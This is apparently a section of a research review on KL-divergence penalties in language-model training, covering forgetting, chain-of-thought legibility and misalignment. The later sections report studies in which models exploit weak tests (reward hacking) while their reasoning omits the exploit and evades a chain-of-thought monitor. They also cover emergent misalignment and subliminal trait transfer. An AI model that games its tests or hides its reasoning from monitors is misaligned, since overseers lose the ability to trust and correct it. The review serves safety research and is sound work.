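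*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), the source of the visual navigation test described earlier, also reports this contrast with supervised fine-tuning. The starting model could already handle the changed directions in that test, so the supervised model lost a skill as well as failing to generalise. Reinforcement learning also did better on unfamiliar images, but the model first needed supervised fine-tuning to stabilise its output format.

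The learning rate used in supervised training complicates these comparisons. Chen and colleagues found that lowering it from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ reduced forgetting, but the model no longer reached the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes through the data. Part of the forgetting therefore comes from the large updates that supervised training needs to learn the task.

Later work makes the advantage of reinforcement learning look less general. The link between KL and forgetting did not always hold in Chen and colleagues' own experiments. Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics also caused forgetting, and that training on the same data changed Qwen's and Gemma's performance in opposite directions on many other tasks. Their explanation is that training spreads a preference for certain strategies to similar prompts. Performance then falls on tasks that need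 a strategy training has suppressed, even if the policy has stayed fairly close to its starting point on the training problems.

Supervised fine-tuning still caused broader losses in their experiments, particularly for Gemma. The demonstrations came from a larger Qwen model, which probably made them a better match for Qwen than for Gemma. The Qwen model trained on them beat the models trained by reinforcement learning on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

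### What offline training has to replace

On-policy training keeps the model close to the starting model even without a penalty. Offline training lacks this effect because its dataset stays fixed while the policy changes. Chen and colleagues trained on the starting model's own correct answers and still saw severe forgetting. When they generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, the model forgot little or nothing and matched or exceeded ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the new task. A developer can thus get much of the benefit of on-policy training from a series of offline rounds, without sampling at every step.

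A dataset can also cause little forgetting if its answers are close to those the model would reach through on-policy training. Supervised fine-tuning on answers saved from a reinforcement learning run reduced forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments and in Shenfeld and colleagues' toy problem. This method requires an online run first. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering supervised data instead, which takes less compute, to narrow the gap in generalisation in models that handle images and text.

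The case for an explicit penalty is stronger in offline training, because the loss may contain nothing else that keeps the policy close to the reference. But the penalty has to measure drift on answers that the policy itself gives. HyPO's KL term does this, unlike DPO's loss. Neither *RL's Razor* nor *Retaining by Doing* reports adding a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, which would be the most direct test of whether a penalty can replace answers freshly sampled from the policy.

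## Effects of the penalty on written reasoning and on misaligned behaviour

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can have a second model read this text for signs of misconduct. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes such monitoring as potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone, but also reports researchers' worry that changes in training could undermine it. Developers have usually tested the starting model for harmful behaviour. The safety case for a reference-policy penalty is that it should keep the reasoning readable and the behaviour close to that of this tested model.

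A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee the second of these, because a rare harmful answer can become much more common while adding little to the KL divergence, just as a rare exploit of a learned reward can. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the penalty makes models safer in practice.

### Illegible reasoning

Training that rewards only the final answer can produce reasoning that people can't follow. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* compares 14 models. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often drifted into nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters, then returned to coherent prose for the final answer. The reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models was more legible. Harder questions led to less legible reasoning, and larger models trained in the same way tended to be worse. When the researchers cut the reasoning off at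 a legibility threshold, accuracy fell by 53%, so the unreadable part seems to contribute to the answer.

This comparison doesn't isolate the KL term, because the models also differ in size, data and other parts of their training.

In theory, a penalty should discourage gibberish. A token that the policy almost always writes but the reference would write once in a million times adds 13.8 nats to the KL divergence. At β = 0.001, a hundred such tokens add about 1.4 to the penalty, which is more than a typical reward of 1 for a correct answer. But GRPO's k3 loss caps the penalty's pull on each token. The reference also predicts each token from the text before it, so it may give nonsense a fair probability once the passage has become nonsense. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the penalty and have people rate the reasoning.

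### Exploits that the reasoning doesn't mention

Readable reasoning is useful to a monitor only if it reflects what the model does. In *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, found that a KL penalty can make the reasoning less faithful to the model's behaviour. They trained models on programming problems whose tests had known weaknesses. In the prompt, they told the model about the weaknesses and asked it not to exploit them. They kept only problems that the model solved less than 2% of the time and rewarded it for passing the tests, so exploiting the weaknesses was by far the easiest way to earn the reward.

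The models learned to exploit the tests with or without a penalty. Golechha and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the reasoning matched the output, and called it unfaithful if, for example, it described an honest attempt before an answer that exploited the tests. They ran Olmo 3 32B with three random seeds, both without a penalty and with β = 0.02, changing nothing else. The reasoning was consistently less faithful with the penalty. In a single pair of runs with Qwen2.5 32B, about 70% of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly 100% with it. They suggest that Qwen's high starting rate could come from earlier fine-tuning on correct solutions to similar problems.

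The Olmo result is good evidence that the penalty caused the difference in this setting, because the effect recurred across seeds. The Qwen result adds some support but could depend more on chance.

### The penalty as a hidden reward on reasoning

The researchers explicitly rewarded the format of the reasoning but not its content. But the penalty applies to every token, so it works like an extra reward of −β log(π/π_ref) for each token of reasoning. Golechha and colleagues explain the result with a framework from Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which splits the total reward into an output reward and a reasoning reward. The two conflict if reasoning that scores well can't describe the steps needed for a high-scoring output. Here the output reward favours exploiting the tests, while the penalty favours the reference's usual reasoning about how to solve the problem.

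An example shows when this would happen. Suppose the reference describes the exploit in its reasoning 1% of the time, and uses it half the time after describing it and 2% of the time after ordinary reasoning. The table gives the KL, in nats, for a policy that always exploits the tests and always reasons in the way shown.

| | Reasoning describes the exploit | Reasoning omits it |
|---|---|---|
| KL from the reasoning | 4.61 | 0.01 |
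| KL from the output | 0.69 | 3.91 |
| Total | 5.30 | 3.92 |

Both policies earn the same reward from the tests, so they differ only in their penalty, which is about 1.4 nats lower for the policy that omits the exploit from its reasoning. This depends on the model being able to exploit the tests without reasoning about it. If the reference model exploited them less than about 0.5% of the time after ordinary reasoning, describing the exploit would have the lower total penalty. Golechha and colleagues therefore checked whether Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini could find known exploits without writing any reasoning, and the models almost always could.

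A token-by-token penalty increases the pressure because it ignores each token's effect on later ones. The reasoning tokens then incur the full difference between 4.61 and 0.01, even though describing the exploit would reduce the penalty on the output. The study used a GRPO-style penalty, so this probably applies to its runs.

Golechha and colleagues tested the explanation by applying the KL penalty only to the output tokens. This roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning, which is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning tokens was part of the cause. Since about half of the reasoning remained unfaithful, there were probably other causes too. The model may have kept a habit of writing about honest solutions, or memorised a few exploits that worked on every problem. They consider both possibilities but think suppression by the KL term is the main explanation. In their runs, unfaithful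 reasoning also stayed closer to the reference policy, as their explanation predicts.

The penalty contributed only about 2–3% of the total loss, but a small coefficient can evidently matter when the main reward is the same for two kinds of reasoning.

Subtracting 0.5 from the reward when the reasoning was unfaithful made the reasoning almost entirely faithful, even with the KL penalty in place. For comparison, the reward for passing the tests was 4. However, the same judge applied the deduction and measured faithfulness, and the researchers warn that a model could learn to satisfy such a judge without becoming easier to monitor.

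### Unfaithful reasoning without a penalty

Removing the penalty isn't enough to make reasoning faithful. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano using a GRPO-style objective with no KL term. For each of three tasks, they trained one version with a reward that matched the instructions and another with a reward that conflicted with them. For example, the prompt set a word limit, but the conflicting reward went only to answers that exceeded it.

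The models trained on faulty rewards learned to exploit them in 87% of their answers on average. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of those answers. On the word-limit task, some answers were three times too long, although the reasoning was mainly about staying within the limit.

Yan and Hewitt argue that models mostly reason about what the prompt asks for, but that training also teaches them behaviour the prompt doesn't mention. This may explain why Olmo's reasoning was more faithful without a penalty in the other study, where the prompt described the weaknesses in the tests. As a remedy, Yan and Hewitt had a language model infer from earlier answers and their scores what the reward favoured, and then put that description in the training prompts. Two measures of how well a monitor could use the reasoning, both on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.24 and 0.42 on average.

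### Faithful reasoning and wider misalignment

Golechha and colleagues also tested their trained models for misaligned behaviour outside the programming task. Models that exploited the tests with fully faithful reasoning had about three times the misalignment rate of models with unfaithful reasoning. The rate was high both in the run without a KL penalty and in the run that combined the penalty with a reward for faithfulness, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the lower rate in models with unfaithful reasoning.

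The researchers hypothesise that a model that reasons openly about cheating may learn a more general willingness to cheat, while one that doesn't may only memorise particular exploits. If this is right, a penalty could reduce misalignment elsewhere while making the cheating harder to detect. A low misalignment score would then be less reassuring to developers, because the penalised model still exploits its tests.

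Golechha and colleagues call the work preliminary. The same few simple exploits worked on every problem, and larger models may reason more faithfully to begin with. Developers might also filter out exploitable problems before training. The researchers don't know whether the leading laboratories use KL penalties, so they can't estimate how often the effect occurs in commercial training. They recommend that companies claiming not to train on a model's reasoning also disclose any indirect pressure of this kind.

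### KL penalties against emergent misalignment

The evidence that a penalty keeps behaviour close to a vetted model is stronger in supervised fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a KL penalty towards the original model prevents it.

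Qwen2.5 models were fine-tuned on insecure code or on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice, with about 5,400 examples in each dataset. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged misaligned, first without the penalty and then with a penalty weight of 0.1.

| Training data | 7B, unrelated questions | 7B, same subject as training | 32B, unrelated questions |
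|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0, 0.4 | 51.6, 25.7 | 4.2, 0.0 |
| Legal | 25.3, 2.2 | 22.7, 8.7 | 40.8, 5.8 |
| Medical | 19.8, 1.6 | 51.7, 35.8 | 35.4, 2.5 |
| Security | 26.3, 2.0 | 16.8, 6.6 | 40.8, 2.9 |

The penalty reduced misalignment on unrelated questions by at least 85% in every case. A weaker penalty reduced it much less. At a weight of 0.01, the 7B model trained on medical advice still gave misaligned answers to 15.4% of unrelated questions.

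Kaczér and colleagues computed the penalty on the stored training examples, but it also restrained the model on questions outside the dataset. This qualifies the earlier conclusion from DPO and HyPO that an offline penalty has to measure drift on the policy's own answers. The penalty may have worked because, unlike DPO's loss, it compares the full next-token distributions of the policy and the reference model throughout each example. It still can't directly detect drift on other text.

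The last column for the 7B model shows that the penalty also made the model learn less from the training data. This is useful when the data is harmful, but the penalty can also prevent a model from learning harmless tasks. Kaczér and colleagues trained models to simplify arithmetic expressions with swapped operator meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Models with ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three altered versions, while the penalised models scored 1% or less.

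The penalty did not lower scores on every task. On questions in Faroese, which the model had probably seen little of, the penalised model scored 44.6% and the unpenalised one 41.6%. A plausible explanation is that the arithmetic task contradicts what the original model learned, while the Faroese task mostly adds to it. With GRPO on GSM8K, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 90.7% without a penalty, 87.7% at β = 0.1 and 61.3% at β = 1, which was below its starting score of 66.3%. The team did not report misalignment rates for these reinforcement learning runs, so the runs show that the penalty can lower scores but don't test whether it makes the model safer.

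As an alternative to the KL penalty, Kaczér and colleagues prefer mixing in 5% of ordinary instruction data. They choose examples to which deliberately misaligned models assign much lower probability than the aligned model does, and leave out refusals. With the 7B model, this kept misalignment on unrelated questions below 1.5% without limiting what the model learned from its training data. But with the 32B model, the KL penalty gave lower misalignment on three of the four datasets. The main reason to mix in data is therefore that it preserves the model's ability to learn.

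These scores call for caution because most come from single runs, and because *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is sensitive to minor properties of the training data. In that paper's experiments, differences in answer length explained much of why a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once.

### Misalignment passed on through harmless-looking data

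A model can also pick up misalignment from data with no visible harmful content. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, instructed a teacher model to be malicious and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed recognisable traces of the instruction and fine-tuned a student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on up to 10,000 of the sequences. The student then gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions. This transfer of a hidden trait is called subliminal learning.

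The team tried several strengths of KL penalty, with three random seeds for each. Task accuracy here measures performance on the number sequences.

| | Misaligned answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 29.6% | 99.9% |
| KL weight 0.5 | 26.3% | 99.2% |
| KL weight 1 | 20.1% | 96.4% |
| KL weight 2 | 9.9% | 91.1% |
| KL weight 5 | 3.6% | 87.6% |
| Targeted penalty | 6.5% | 99.9% |

A KL weight of 0.5 barely reduced misalignment. Raising it to 5 removed most of the misalignment but lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points. The penalty limits all changes to the model, including those needed to learn the task.

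The targeted penalty in the last row limits only change along the direction in which a malicious instruction shifts the model's probabilities. Liu, Dong and colleagues find this direction before training, using a fixed set of questions with safe and malicious answers. During training, they measure how far the student has moved along it and add a penalty only when the movement leaves a narrow band around zero. This method protected against misalignment nearly as well as the strongest KL penalty, without the loss of accuracy, although its misalignment rate varied by about 5 points between seeds.

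The targeted method requires developers to know which trait they want to prevent. A KL penalty can also restrain traits that nobody thought to test for, but in these experiments most of that protection came with a clear loss of accuracy.
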